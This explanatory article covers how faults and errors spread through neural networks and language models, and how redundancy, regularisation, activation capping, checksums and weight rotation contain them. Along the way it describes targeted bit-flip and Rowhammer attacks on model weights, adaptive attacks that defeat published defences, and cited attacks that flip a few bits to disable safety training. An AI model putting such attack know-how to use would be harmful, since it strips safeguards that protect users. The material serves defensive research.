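# Redundancy and regularisation as defences against spreading errors in AI systems

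## How one error spreads through an AI system, and two ways to contain it

Engineers use redundancy and regularisation to keep a small defect in an AI system from making the whole system fail. Redundancy means building in more components than the task needs, so that some can fail without the system failing. Regularisation means any constraint or penalty during training that favours smoother or simpler functions. The kinds that matter here limit how much a network enlarges a disturbance.

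A *fault* is the original defect or disturbance, such as a flipped bit in a memory chip, dirt on a camera lens, a poisoned training record (one that an attacker planted) or a false statement in a document. An *error* is a wrong value, output or claim that results from a fault and that the system can pass on. Many faults produce no error. Those that do are hard to notice in machine learning because the system usually keeps running. *Robust AI*, a chapter of the textbook MLSysBook, compares this with ordinary software, which often crashes or prints a message, whereas an image classifier returns the wrong label.

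### From a flipped bit to a wrong answer

A neural network processes data in a series of *layers*, using *weights*, which are numbers set by training and stored in memory as bits. A large language model has billions of them. Each layer multiplies a list of input numbers by its weights, adds up the products, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the resulting numbers, called *activations*, to the next layer. The last layer produces scores for the possible answers, which in a language model are candidates for the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the *training loss*, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones on the training data.

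Cosmic radiation, voltage noise and ageing hardware can all flip a bit. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives typical rates per bit: 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ for datacentre memory with error-correcting codes, 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ for memory on the processor chip, and up to 10⁻⁵ for hardware exposed to radiation. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each occupies 128 billion bits, so even a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ would flip about 13 of them.

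The effect of a bit flip depends heavily on which bit is flipped. In the common 16-bit format float16, five of the bits hold an exponent, and flipping the top one from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Flipping the last bit of the same weight changes it by less than a thousandth of its value. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped single bits in three open-weight language models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini scored 84.00% without faults and 62.79% when the flip hit the top exponent bit of an activation. Flips at random positions did much less harm. Averaged over the three models, they lowered BoolQ accuracy from 83.71% to 79.47% at the most sensitive stage of the computation, and hardly at all at others.

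A corrupted weight causes an error in a layer's output when it is multiplied by an activation. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, write this output error as Δy = x · ΔW, the activation times the error in the weight. In OPT-125M, a small language model, they traced catastrophic failures to one input channel whose activation reached about 6, while activations in neighbouring channels mostly stayed within 0.2 of zero. The same change to a weight therefore causes an output error at least thirty times larger in that channel than in most neighbouring channels.

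The error then passes through the remaining layers, where it can grow or shrink. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy held steady when the fault occurred in an early or middle layer, because later computation diluted it, but dropped when the fault occurred in one of the last three or four. If the error reaches the final scores and changes which token the model chooses, the model uses that token as input for the next one, so the effects can keep spreading after the miscalculation has ended. A corrupted weight is worse because it distorts every later token. On HumanEval, a programming test, the three models averaged 42.43% without faults, 40.18% after a corrupted activation early in the run and 38.23% after a corrupted weight.

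Wen and colleagues injected random bit flips into models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters and classified the corrupted outputs. At high flip rates, meaningless tokens dominated. At low rates, most of the corrupted answers were fluent and grammatical but contained a wrong derivation or a contradiction. Such answers are harder to reject than gibberish, and they can become input to a second model, or to an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a web browser), which then treats them as fact. Nothing in the text shows that a memory fault caused the error. Conventional software has the same weakness. MLSysBook describes a case at Facebook in which a hardware fault occasionally produced a file size of zero for a valid file. The next program accepted the figure, and entries went missing from a database.

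Faults during training have longer-lasting effects, because each training step starts from the weights that the last one produced. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained models on machines that a cloud operator had pulled from service for silently miscalculating. Most of the disturbances were small, but training could still end at different weights, and the training loss sometimes spiked. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, studied such faults under controlled conditions in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. As a remedy, they flagged suspicious updates and recomputed the latest step, which is a simple form of redundancy.

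### Redundancy: outvoting an error

Suppose three models answer the same yes-or-no question, and each is wrong on 5% of inputs. Several models that answer the same question and whose answers the system combines form an *ensemble*. Here the combining rule is a majority vote, which goes wrong when exactly two of the models err or when all three do. If they err independently, each with probability p, then a given pair errs while the third model is right with probability p²(1−p). There are three such pairs, and all three models err together with probability p³:

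P(majority wrong) = 3p²(1−p) + p³

For p = 0.05 this gives 3 × 0.0025 × 0.95 + 0.000125 = 0.00725, or 0.725%, about a seventh of the error rate of one model. At p = 0.01 the vote cuts the error rate to about a thirty-fourth of one model's. At p = 0.5 the vote leaves the error rate unchanged, and above that it increases it.

The calculation assumes that the models fail independently. If all three fail on the same 5% of inputs, the vote also fails on 5%. *Error correlation* is the extent to which two components fail on the same inputs more often than chance would predict, and it is usually high between models with similar training data. A *common-mode failure* occurs when one cause makes several redundant components fail together. Huang and colleagues found one while testing a safeguard in which the model generates the first token of its answer twice and starts again if the two copies differ.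 The check caught 82.20% of the harmful faults and delayed the first token by only 3.37%. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the stored context used to generate both copies, so both were wrong in the same way.

In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a dependable machine out of parts that sometimes fail. He began with what happens when errors go uncorrected. A memory element that holds one bit and accidentally flips it in 1% of cycles is right only about 57% of the time after a hundred cycles, which is close to chance. His first remedy was to run the same information through three copies of a network and take the majority result.

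Von Neumann's voting element can itself fail, with some probability ε, so no output can be more reliable than the last element that produces it. Repeated voting holds errors down only if ε is below 1/6. With worse elements, the result drifts towards a coin toss however good the starting data. Some error remains even below 1/6: elements that fail 8% of the time leave a system that errs a little over 10% of the time. The construction for which von Neumann could give a full proof required ε below 0.73% and roughly tripled the number of parts for each further stage of depth, which he called impractical. He then designed systems that carry each signal on a large bundle of wires and scramble the wires between stages to keep the inputs to each vote independent.

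Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, turned the three-way vote into a design rule for computers on space and military missions. *Triple modular redundancy* means triplicating each module of a machine and voting on the results. Their formula for modules of reliability r, R = 3r² − 2r³, gives the vote above in terms of successes, so a reliability of 0.95 becomes 0.99275. Their more instructive finding is that frequent votes protect a computer better than a single vote at the end. A computer that has to run for as long as its average time to failure has a 37% chance of surviving. Triplicating the entire machine and voting once at the end lowers this to 31%, because at least two of the three copies will usually have failed. Dividing the machine into 60 modules, and triplicating and voting on each, raises it to 95% if the voters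 are perfect. Reaching 95% with voters that are 99.9% reliable takes 67 modules and 3.2 times the original hardware. Frequent votes stop an error while it is still confined to one module, which suggests that in a long chain of AI models a single vote over the final answers may come too late.

These formulas count failures but do not specify what a failed component sends. A *Byzantine component* may send any value, including the most harmful one. A three-way majority vote with a reliable voter can tolerate one Byzantine component, provided the other two components are right on that input.

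### Regularisation: limiting how far an error grows

Redundancy leaves each network as it is. Regularisation changes the network, so that a disturbance grows less on its way through. The quantity to watch is the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest factor by which a function can enlarge a change in its input. In symbols it is the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′, where the bars stand for the size of the difference.

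When one layer feeds the next, the factors multiply. If each of three layers can at most double a change, together they can enlarge it at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times, so a disturbance of 0.01 at the input grows to at most 0.08. A typical disturbance grows less, because it reaches this limit only if every layer enlarges it by the maximum. Small differences in the factor have large effects over many layers. Over 32 layers, a factor of 2 per layer permits growth of about four billion times, a factor of 1.1 permits growth of about 21 times, and a factor of 0.9 guarantees that the disturbance shrinks to at most about 3% of its original size.

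A common way to reduce the factors is to train the network to minimise the loss plus λ times a penalty, for instance on large weights, instead of the loss alone. λ sets how much accuracy on the training data the designer will give up for a function that reacts less to changes in its input. However, a network that hardly reacts to changes in its input also hardly reacts to the changes that should alter its answer. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent.

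The method relies on damage growing with the size of the disturbance. That is reasonable for sensor noise or a slightly altered photograph, but much less so for the weight that jumps from 0.01 to 655. Only one bit has changed, but the numerical disturbance is enormous, and a bound eight times as large is too loose to rule anything out. In addition, the constant defined above describes changes to the input, whereas a flipped weight changes the function itself. The method is also hard to apply to language. As NIST notes, text is discrete, and one changed word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so it is unclear what would count as a "small" false claim from one agent to another.

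### Random errors and targeted attacks

A *random error* is one that no one chose, such as the result of a hardware fault or an ordinary model mistake. A *targeted attack* is an error that an opponent chose for its effect on the system, and it can cause failure with far fewer changes. In 500 trials, Liu and Chen randomly flipped 3 in every 10,000 of the bits that store OPT-125M's weights, or about 200,000 flips per trial. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse, and set the threshold for catastrophic failure at 100. The model stayed below that threshold in 474 trials and failed in the other 26, with a perplexity of 6,442 in the worst trial. They also cite an attack that wrecked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with three chosen flips.

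Their random trials also contained such bits. When they replayed the flips from some of the catastrophic trials one by one, they found single bits that could make the model fail on their own. Random faults seldom hit these bits, but an attacker can search for them, so a failure rate measured under random faults is a poor guide to what an attack can do. Both defences have the same weakness. An attacker can search for inputs on which all three voting models are wrong, or for the disturbance that every layer stretches most, in which case reaching the eightfold ceiling is no longer a remote possibility.

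Most research on targeted attacks concerns the *adversarial example*, an input changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Attackers usually make one by following the *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. They take a step in that direction, trim the total change back to the permitted size, and repeat, perhaps a thousand times.

How well an attack works depends on what the attacker knows. In what NIST calls a black-box attack, the attacker can submit inputs and see outputs but knows little or nothing else. Even so, recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that, and send the result to the real target. This works because adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool others, a property called *transferability*. A white-box attacker has the full model, including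 its weights and training data, and gray-box attacks fall in between. Liu and Chen treat knowledge of the defence as a separate level, above an attacker who has the deployed weights and gradients but does not know how the defence is configured.

An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, one of which was an ensemble. Nearly all of the papers proposing these defences had reported adaptive attacks, but those attacks were too weak.

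*Gradient masking* occurs when a defence looks strong only because it hides the gradient, the direction an attack would follow to find harmful inputs. Those inputs still exist, and an attacker who estimates the gradient another way will find them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine defences accepted at one leading conference depended on gradient masking, and they broke six of the seven completely and one partly. One warning sign is a black-box attack that succeeds more often than a white-box one.

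*Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly when an attacker can alter each input up to a stated limit. In tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Athalye and colleagues let an attacker shift each pixel value by up to 3.1% of its range. A network trained on adversarial examples had a robust accuracy of 47%, while four of the gradient-masking defences scored between 0% and 9%. Robust accuracy is measured against the best attack tried so far, so a better attack can lower it.

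A *certificate* is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the output. The three-layer network above has a simple certificate. Changing the input by at most 0.01 changes each score by at most 0.08, so the top answer cannot change if it leads the runner-up by more than 0.16. For large networks, NIST points to randomised smoothing, which takes a model's most likely answer over many noisy versions of the input and yields certificates for some inputs but not all. A certificate for input changes of up to 0.01 does not cover a change of 0.02 or a flipped bit in the weights.

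## Failed neurons and corrupted weights inside one network

A certificate can also cover failures inside a network. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, treated a neural network as a distributed system, meaning a set of separate components that exchange messages. The components are neurons, each computing one activation, and the paper works out how many can fail before the output becomes unacceptable. A neuron can crash, after which it sends 0, or become Byzantine and send any value. Their analysis excludes retraining after a failure because a flight controller, for example, cannot stop in mid-air to retrain.

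Designers rarely know the smallest network that would do a job, so they build a larger one, which may have neurons to spare. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui measure this *over-provisioning* by accuracy instead of by counting neurons. Suppose the task allows the output to be off by ε, and the intact network is never off by more than a smaller amount ε′. The difference, ε − ε′, is how much error failures may add.

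### How many neurons can fail

Take a network with a single layer of neurons whose activations lie between 0 and 1. Let w_m be the largest weight, ignoring its sign, on any connection from that layer to the output. A neuron that crashes removes its activation times its weight from the output, which is at most w_m. If N neurons crash, the output shifts by at most N · w_m, so the network stays accurate to ε as long as

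N ≤ (ε − ε′) / w_m

With a permitted error of 0.10, an intact error of 0.05 and a largest weight of 0.01, any five neurons can crash on any input without pushing the error past the limit. The bound is tight, because a sixth crash can exceed the limit if all six neurons have the largest weight and were sending values close to 1, and the intact network was already off by 0.05 in the same direction on that input. An attacker who could choose which neurons to disable would look for this case.

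Byzantine neurons are harder to tolerate. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that if signal size is unlimited, a single Byzantine neuron can defeat a network of any size. A neuron in the last layer can do this by sending a number large enough to push the output past the margin. Any guarantee against Byzantine neurons therefore requires a cap on signal size, an idea borrowed from biology, where a synapse can carry only so much charge.

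For a network with several layers, the bound has to follow each error forward through all the layers after it. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call the result the *forward error propagation*, or Fep:

Fep = C · Σ f(l) · K^(L−l) · w(L+1) · Π [N(l′) − f(l′)] · w(l′)

The symbols have these meanings:

- L is the number of layers, and the sum Σ runs over every layer l from 1 to L.
- f(l) is the number of failed neurons in layer l, and N(l) is the total number of neurons there.
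- w(l) is the largest weight on any connection into layer l. The output counts as layer L+1, so w(L+1) is the largest weight into the output.
- K is the Lipschitz constant of the neuron's nonlinear function, which is its steepest slope.
- C is the cap on signals. If signals lie between 0 and C, it is also the most by which a failed neuron's signal can be wrong.
- The product Π runs over every layer l′ between the failure and the output, and equals 1 if there are none.

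The network tolerates the failures if Fep is no larger than ε − ε′.

In an example network with two layers of 100 neurons, K = 0.25 and C = 1. The largest weight into layer two is 0.1, and the largest weight into the output is 0.01. If one neuron in layer one fails, its signal is wrong by at most 1. Each neuron in layer two then receives a sum that is wrong by at most 0.1, and the slope of 0.25 reduces this error to at most 0.025. Each of these 100 errors reaches the output through a weight of at most 0.01, so the output shifts by at most 100 × 0.025 × 0.01 = 0.025.

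A failure in layer two would shift the output by at most 0.01. The extra layer makes the worst case 2.5 times larger because K · N(2) · w(2) = 0.25 × 100 × 0.1 = 2.5. When this product is above 1, the bound is looser for early failures than for late ones. When it is below 1, the layers in between always dampen the error.

The same reasoning covers a faulty connection, the theory's closest equivalent to a corrupted weight. If the cap also limits what the connection delivers, the error in the neuron it feeds is at most C · K. In the example, that limit is 0.25, and the resulting change in the network's output is at most 0.0025.

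### Spare neurons, small weights and capped signals

Doubling both weights in the example raises the largest possible shift from 0.025 to 0.1. With a margin of 0.1, the original network tolerates four failures in layer one and the network with doubled weights tolerates one.

Spare neurons help only if they share the work of existing ones. Adding 100 neurons to layer two without changing the largest weights would double the bound to 0.05, since twice as many neurons could pass the error on. If the designer instead replaces every neuron in layer one with two copies and halves the weights on their outgoing connections, the network computes the same function, but the failure of one copy shifts the output by at most 0.0125. Both changes are useless against a Byzantine neuron without the cap, because a large enough signal cancels the benefit of any small weight.

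The copied layer tolerates twice as many failures, but it also has twice as many neurons that can fail. If hardware faults disable a fixed share of neurons, copying the layer doesn't improve the worst-case bound. This matters for large language models because memory faults occur at a certain rate per bit, and a larger model has more bits. Wen and colleagues found that some larger models started losing accuracy at lower error rates than several smaller ones, although they caution that size alone does not determine robustness.

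All three measures make learning harder. A neuron with a gentle slope distinguishes less sharply between inputs, so the network may need more neurons and more training time. Small weights also require more neurons, because more weights must add up to the same total, and a larger network needs more data to learn the task rather than memorise its examples. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui describe this trade-off but do not measure it.

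An engineer can compute the bound from the weights alone, which makes it practical. In a follow-up paper, *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017) imagined a satellite chip with 150 neurons that may lose 50 of them over ten years. There are about 2 × 10⁴⁰ ways to lose 50, and a full test would have to try each one on every possible input. But the worst-case bound can be far too pessimistic for ordinary failures, so they also replaced the largest weights in the formula with average ones. They compared the results with experiments on small random networks and on networks that classify handwritten digits, and concluded that the most robust networks have low weights of similar size.

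Many modern networks use nonlinear functions with no upper limit. This is manageable for crashes, because a crashed neuron is wrong only by the value it should have sent. But a bit flip can produce a value the network has never computed before, limited only by the largest number the format can hold, which is 65,504 in float16. With C = 65,504, the bound in the example grows from 0.025 to about 1,638, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

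### Capping activations against random faults

Engineers can reduce the effect of a fault by capping the network's activations. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) describes Ranger, a tool that does this automatically. Ranger runs the network on about a fifth of the training data and records the highest and lowest activations in each layer. It then adds a step after the layer that changes any value outside this range to the nearest limit. The changed value is usually still wrong, but the later layers can often tolerate the smaller error. In one test, a fault changed a driving network's steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°. With Ranger, the same fault gave 156.91°.

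The caps also have to cover some of the steps between layers. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a fault turns a 2 into 1,026 just after a layer with a cap of 10. The next cap is 1,000, so almost the whole error would get through without another check. Ranger therefore reuses the cap of 10 for operations that cannot produce a larger value than they receive, such as taking the maximum of several numbers.

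Chen and colleagues flipped random single bits in eight networks, with and without Ranger. Across six image classifiers, Ranger cut the share of faults that changed the answer from 14.92% to 0.44%. In two steering networks, it cut that share from 24.98% to 0.49% and from 20.42% to 7.35%. The second steering network, which improved less, has a final step that turns small errors into large changes of angle. Ranger added about 0.5% to the computation and did not reduce accuracy on fault-free inputs.

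These figures come from tests under mild conditions. At most one fault occurred per run, always in the processor's arithmetic, and Chen and colleagues assumed that other hardware already protected the memory. They left out faults in the final layer, where a cap helps little, and tested each network on ten inputs. The tests included no attacker, so the results are evidence only about random errors.

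### Training for failure

Another approach is to make neurons fail during training. *Dropout*, a common form of regularisation, switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step, so that the network cannot learn to depend on any one of them. A switched-off neuron sends 0, as a crashed neuron does in the theory above. El Mhamdi and colleagues mention dropout as a way to prepare for crashes, but in 2017 they knew of no theory that predicted how much it helps. Dropout does not train the network to handle the enormous values that a flipped exponent bit can cause.

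In fault-aware training, engineers inject simulated hardware faults while the network trains so that the weights adapt to them. Researchers have used it on image networks, but *ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes its cost as prohibitive for large language models. Liu and Chen add that retraining may reduce accuracy when no fault occurs. Both groups were proposing alternatives, and neither measured the cost or benefit of fault-aware training for a language model.

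### What random flips do to language models

Most evidence on language models therefore concerns models that had no special preparation. Huang and colleagues published the broadest study in June 2026, using a fault-injection tool called LLMFI. They tested three models of roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters on 13 tasks, including multiple-choice reasoning, mathematics and programming. Each trial flipped one bit at a random place in the model, and they ran ten trials for every question.

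Averaged over the three models, the largest loss of accuracy was about 4 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5 points on tasks that require a longer answer. The worst case was Google's Gemma on the programming test HumanEval, where accuracy fell from 32.22% to 26.91%. These averages combine many harmless flips with a few ruinous ones, so they don't show the effect of a typical flip.

The damage a fault does depends on when it occurs. On multiple-choice questions, a miscalculation did the most damage while the model was producing its first token, which is usually the answer. Later faults changed accuracy by about a tenth of a point or less. For a longer answer, to one mathematics problem, Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth step. At most of these steps the model still got the problem right almost every time, but at two steps accuracy dropped by up to 10%. They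 suspect that these two steps produce tokens on which the rest of the reasoning depends, such as a number used in a later calculation.

Some operations spread an error thinly, while others concentrate it. Language models consist of repeated *blocks*. In each block, one operation expands the list of activations to several times its length and another contracts it again. In the last block, faults in the expanding operation did the least harm. Faults in the contracting operation lowered accuracy on the yes-or-no test BoolQ from 84.00% to 76.78% in Microsoft's Phi, from 82.13% to 72.13% in DeepSeek's model and from 85.01% to 74.58% in Gemma.

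Xie and colleagues also found the contracting operation highly sensitive, but they explain it differently. In the models they studied, a *normalisation* step follows this operation and rescales all activations using their average and spread. Most activations are close to zero and a few are very large. An error that creates another very large value distorts both the average and the spread, so normalisation rescales every activation in the list incorrectly. The two explanations are compatible, and neither study separates them.

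The studies disagree on the role of depth. Xie and colleagues found the earlier blocks somewhat more vulnerable, whereas Huang and colleagues found the last few most vulnerable. Xie and colleagues ran harsher experiments, injecting errors into all the operations of a block at once and always flipping a high-order bit, while Huang and colleagues injected a single fault. A likely explanation is that later blocks can dilute one error but pass on a large cluster of them. The bound allows either outcome, since errors can grow or shrink depending on the weights and slopes of the layers they cross.

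Resilience also depends on the number format. Huang and colleagues rank quantised integers as the most resilient, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16, a 16-bit format popular for language models. The difference comes from the exponent. Bfloat16 has eight exponent bits and float16 has five, so flipping the top exponent bit can multiply a number by 2¹²⁸ in bfloat16 but only by 2¹⁶ in float16. In an 8-bit integer, a flip can change the value by at most about half the format's range.

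*Mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parts for each token, were less affected by corrupted weights because many of the faults fell in idle parts. On the science test ARC, a corrupted weight lowered the score of such a model by 0.66 points, compared with 1.38 points for a conventional model from the same series. A single error in the small component that chooses the experts can still send a token to the wrong ones, but this component holds less than 0.1% of the weights, so random faults seldom occur there.

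Engineers who know where errors grow can concentrate protection there. One method is a checksum on matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in a language model. If a layer multiplies activations A by weights W to get Y, the column sums of Y should equal the column sums of A multiplied by W. A mismatch indicates a calculation error. Huang and colleagues estimate that checking only the multiplications that shorten the list of activations or keep its length would prevent 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss while covering about 31% of the multiplication work.

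This version of the check cannot detect a weight that was already corrupted in memory, because the same wrong weight enters both sides of the comparison and they agree. This is an example of common-mode failure. Catching the error requires a checksum stored before the fault.

### Bits that an attacker chooses

In *SBFA* (2025), Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan tested how much damage a single well-chosen bit flip can do to seven open-weight models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They measured accuracy on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%, and on SST-2, where it scores 50%. With weights in bfloat16, one flip brought every model to 0% on both tests. The largest, Qwen3-14B, had scored 77% on MMLU before the attack. Since random guessing would score above zero, the models had probably stopped giving usable answers.

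Storing weights as 8-bit integers helped a little. When Guo and colleagues could change only the integer weights, one bit flip was enough in 11 of 14 combinations of model and test, and the others took between three and seven. Such models still keep some parameters in floating point, including those used for normalisation. When the attack could also change these, one flip was always enough.

The result assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the model's architecture and weights, which is realistic for a model that anyone can download but much less so for one that a company keeps private. Each accuracy figure comes from 100 examples and is the attacker's best result from three runs. The small test set does not undermine the main finding, because a fall from 77% to 0% is far too large to be a sampling accident. But because the figures come from the best runs, the experiments establish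 that such bits exist and are weaker evidence of how reliably an attacker would find one.

An attacker also has to change the bit in a real machine. *Rowhammer* is a weakness of memory chips in which heavy use of one part of a chip disturbs bits stored nearby. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) cites GPUHammer, a 2025 study in which Lin, Qu and Saileshwar caused such flips in the memory of a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. They needed about 30 hours per memory bank to produce one effective flip, so the attack is feasible on this hardware but slow. Liu and Chen note that Rowhammer can reach only a few vulnerable places in memory, so a model with many critical bits is more exposed than one with a single critical bit. Guo and colleagues found 52 critical bits in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and flipping any one of them was enough to bring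 the model below chance on MMLU.

An attack that destroys a model's accuracy is easy to notice, but attacks can also target its safety training. Tahmasivand and colleagues cite attacks that disable this training by flipping between 5 and 25 bits, after which the model will produce harmful content on request.

Weight clipping defends against corrupted weights by resetting any weight outside the normal range for its layer. It would catch a weight that jumps from 0.01 to 655. Guo and colleagues considered only bit flips that keep the changed weight between the smallest and largest weights already in its layer, so weight clipping would not catch their attack. Ranger caps activations instead, and a weight within its normal range may or may not push an activation out of range. Guo and colleagues tested no defences, so it is unknown whether Ranger's caps would stop their attack.

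A corrupted weight can do great damage while staying within its normal range if it multiplies an outlier, an unusually large activation like the one Liu and Chen found in OPT-125M. Guo and colleagues did not check for outliers, but the critical bits they found clustered in particular layers and components. Guarding one cluster would not be enough, because they still found 18 critical bits when they excluded the most vulnerable component of the Llama model from the search.

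### Correcting, detecting and spreading the damage

Error-correcting memory, the standard protection, stores extra bits with each word of data. The usual version corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two. This handles most random faults in memory but not faults in the processor's arithmetic, and Huang and colleagues point out that some graphics processors and on-chip memories lack full coverage. Phi's average accuracy over 13 tasks was 63.97% after a single bit flip and 61.92% after two flips in the same weight.

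In tests, error-correcting memory has not always stopped adaptive attacks. Tahmasivand and colleagues cite ECCploit, a 2019 attack designed to get Rowhammer flips past the correction. They also cite a field study of memory chips that found faults affecting several bits were becoming more common and recommended stronger codes. Even imperfect correction slows an attacker, since finding usable bits in such memory may take days.

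Tahmasivand and colleagues' LM-Fix checks a model for corruption after each reply, before the user sees it. The model processes a fixed test input, and the system compares the resulting numbers in the last layer with a stored copy from the healthy model. Any difference means that something has changed. To repair the damage, LM-Fix locates the faulty layer and solves a set of linear equations to recover up to 50 original weights per layer. The reference data for this takes up 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory, compared with 200% for two complete spare copies for a majority vote.

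LM-Fix detected 91.1% to 99.8% of random single-bit flips in 500,000 trials on each of ten models, using a test input of 200 tokens, and slowed the models by 1% to 7.7%. Most of the flips it missed were in the least significant bits, and the models predicted text about as well despite them. It also detected every trial of two published attacks that disable safety training, but Tahmasivand and colleagues ran these on only one model.

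Those attacks predate the defence, so they are targeted but not adaptive. An attacker who knew about LM-Fix would look for a change that alters the model's replies but not the result of the fixed test. Nobody has shown that such a change exists, and the high detection rate for random flips does not rule it out. A mixture-of-experts model might be easier to attack this way, since a short test input may never reach the damaged expert. LM-Fix can also miss a momentary miscalculation during the reply, because the fault may be gone by the time the test runs.

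Rotated Robustness, which Liu and Chen introduced in March 2026, tries to remove the critical bits instead of watching for changes to them. It spreads the influence of an outlier activation over many weights. Before a layer multiplies its activations X by its weights W, the method rotates both with a matrix Q chosen so that the two rotations cancel:

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

Here Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns exchanged. With two channels, the activations (6, 0) become about (4.24, 4.24). Spread evenly over 256 channels, an activation of 6 contributes only 0.375 to each. An error in any one weight is then multiplied by a much smaller number, although contributions from several large activations can still add up in the same channel. The theory of failed neurons similarly advises replacing one large contribution with many small ones, but this method requires no extra neurons or retraining.

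Liu and Chen first tested their rotation method with random flips in 3 of every 10,000 bits, a rate far above what ordinary hardware produces. In 1,000 trials, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B failed catastrophically 3.4% of the time without protection, and the method prevented all of these failures. The protected versions of three other models did not fail either. Even with no failures in 1,000 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%. QuaRot, a rotation method that other researchers designed for compressing models, did equally well in this test, so the benefit against random faults seems to come from rotation in general.

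The same experiment included RADAR, an older defence that detects damaged groups of weights and suppresses them. It failed in every trial, which shows that a defence built for a few targeted flips can make dense random damage worse. RADAR checks weights in groups of 512, and at this error rate about seven in ten groups contain at least one flip, so suppressing them disabled much of the model.

In the targeted test, Liu and Chen gave the attacker the protected weights and ran a new search for harmful bits on each protected model. Without a defence, all eight models failed catastrophically after 2 to 18 flips. With Rotated Robustness, two models failed, at the 79th and 99th flips, and the other six survived all 100. QuaRot did worse on the three smallest models, which failed after 40, 43 and 80 flips, and about as well on the other five. With protection, reading the prompt took 5.2% to 14.1%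 longer, and generating each token took 0.5% to 9.8% longer.

Liu and Chen also tested an attacker who knows exactly how they configured the defence. Theirs is the only new defence described here whose designers tested it against an adaptive attack. The attacker needed thousands of flips to reproduce specified failures that a single flip causes in the unprotected model. The test did not let the attacker search for other failures, and someone with the same knowledge might find one that exists only in the rotated model and takes fewer flips.

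Another gap is that all these experiments let the attacker flip bits only in the integer weights of the model's matrix multiplications, and not in the normalisation parameters, the scale factors that convert integers back into ordinary numbers, or the data that describes the rotation. When Guo and colleagues let the attacker change the parameters that remain in floating point, the three combinations of model and test that had needed several flips each needed only one.

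## Training a network to dampen disturbed inputs

Unlike bit flips, which damage the network itself, noise in a photograph or an attacker's changes to it leave the network's weights intact. Engineers can train the network to amplify such disturbances less.

### How a small change grows from layer to layer

Researchers measure the size of a disturbance in two main ways. The *ℓ∞ size* of a change to an image is the largest change to any single number in it (each pixel has three, for red, green and blue). The *ℓ2 size* is the straight-line distance between the old image and the new one, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 here, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change every number by up to 3.1% of its range.

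A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, and it multiplies any change in the input by the same matrix. The result depends on the direction of the change, since a matrix can stretch changes in one direction and shrink them in another. The *spectral norm*, written ‖W‖, is the largest stretch in any direction, measured in ℓ2. The usual nonlinear functions do not enlarge changes. ReLU, for example, only replaces negative numbers with zero. The product of the spectral norms therefore limits the Lipschitz constant L of a network with K layers:

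L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖

An error that starts inside the network grows by at most the product for the layers after it, much as in the bound for failed neurons.

The product of the layers' spectral norms can greatly overstate how much a disturbance grows, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product allows fourfold growth, but together the two layers leave every disturbance unchanged.

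### From a Lipschitz constant to a guarantee

A classifier chooses the class with the highest score, and its *margin* is the difference between that score and the second-highest. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with a known Lipschitz constant, explains how to turn the margin into a certificate.

Let an attacker change the input by a distance d, measured in ℓ2. The list of scores then moves by at most L · d. Suppose the top score falls by a and a rival's score rises by b, so that the lead shrinks by a + b. Since a² + b² cannot exceed (L · d)², the sum a + b is largest when a and b are equal, and it is then √2 · L · d. The top class cannot change as long as this is smaller than the margin, which means as long as

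d < margin / (√2 · L)

If three layers can each double a change, L = 8. With a margin of 0.5, the guaranteed distance is then 0.5 / 11.31 = 0.044. With the same margin and L = 1, it is 0.354, eight times as far.

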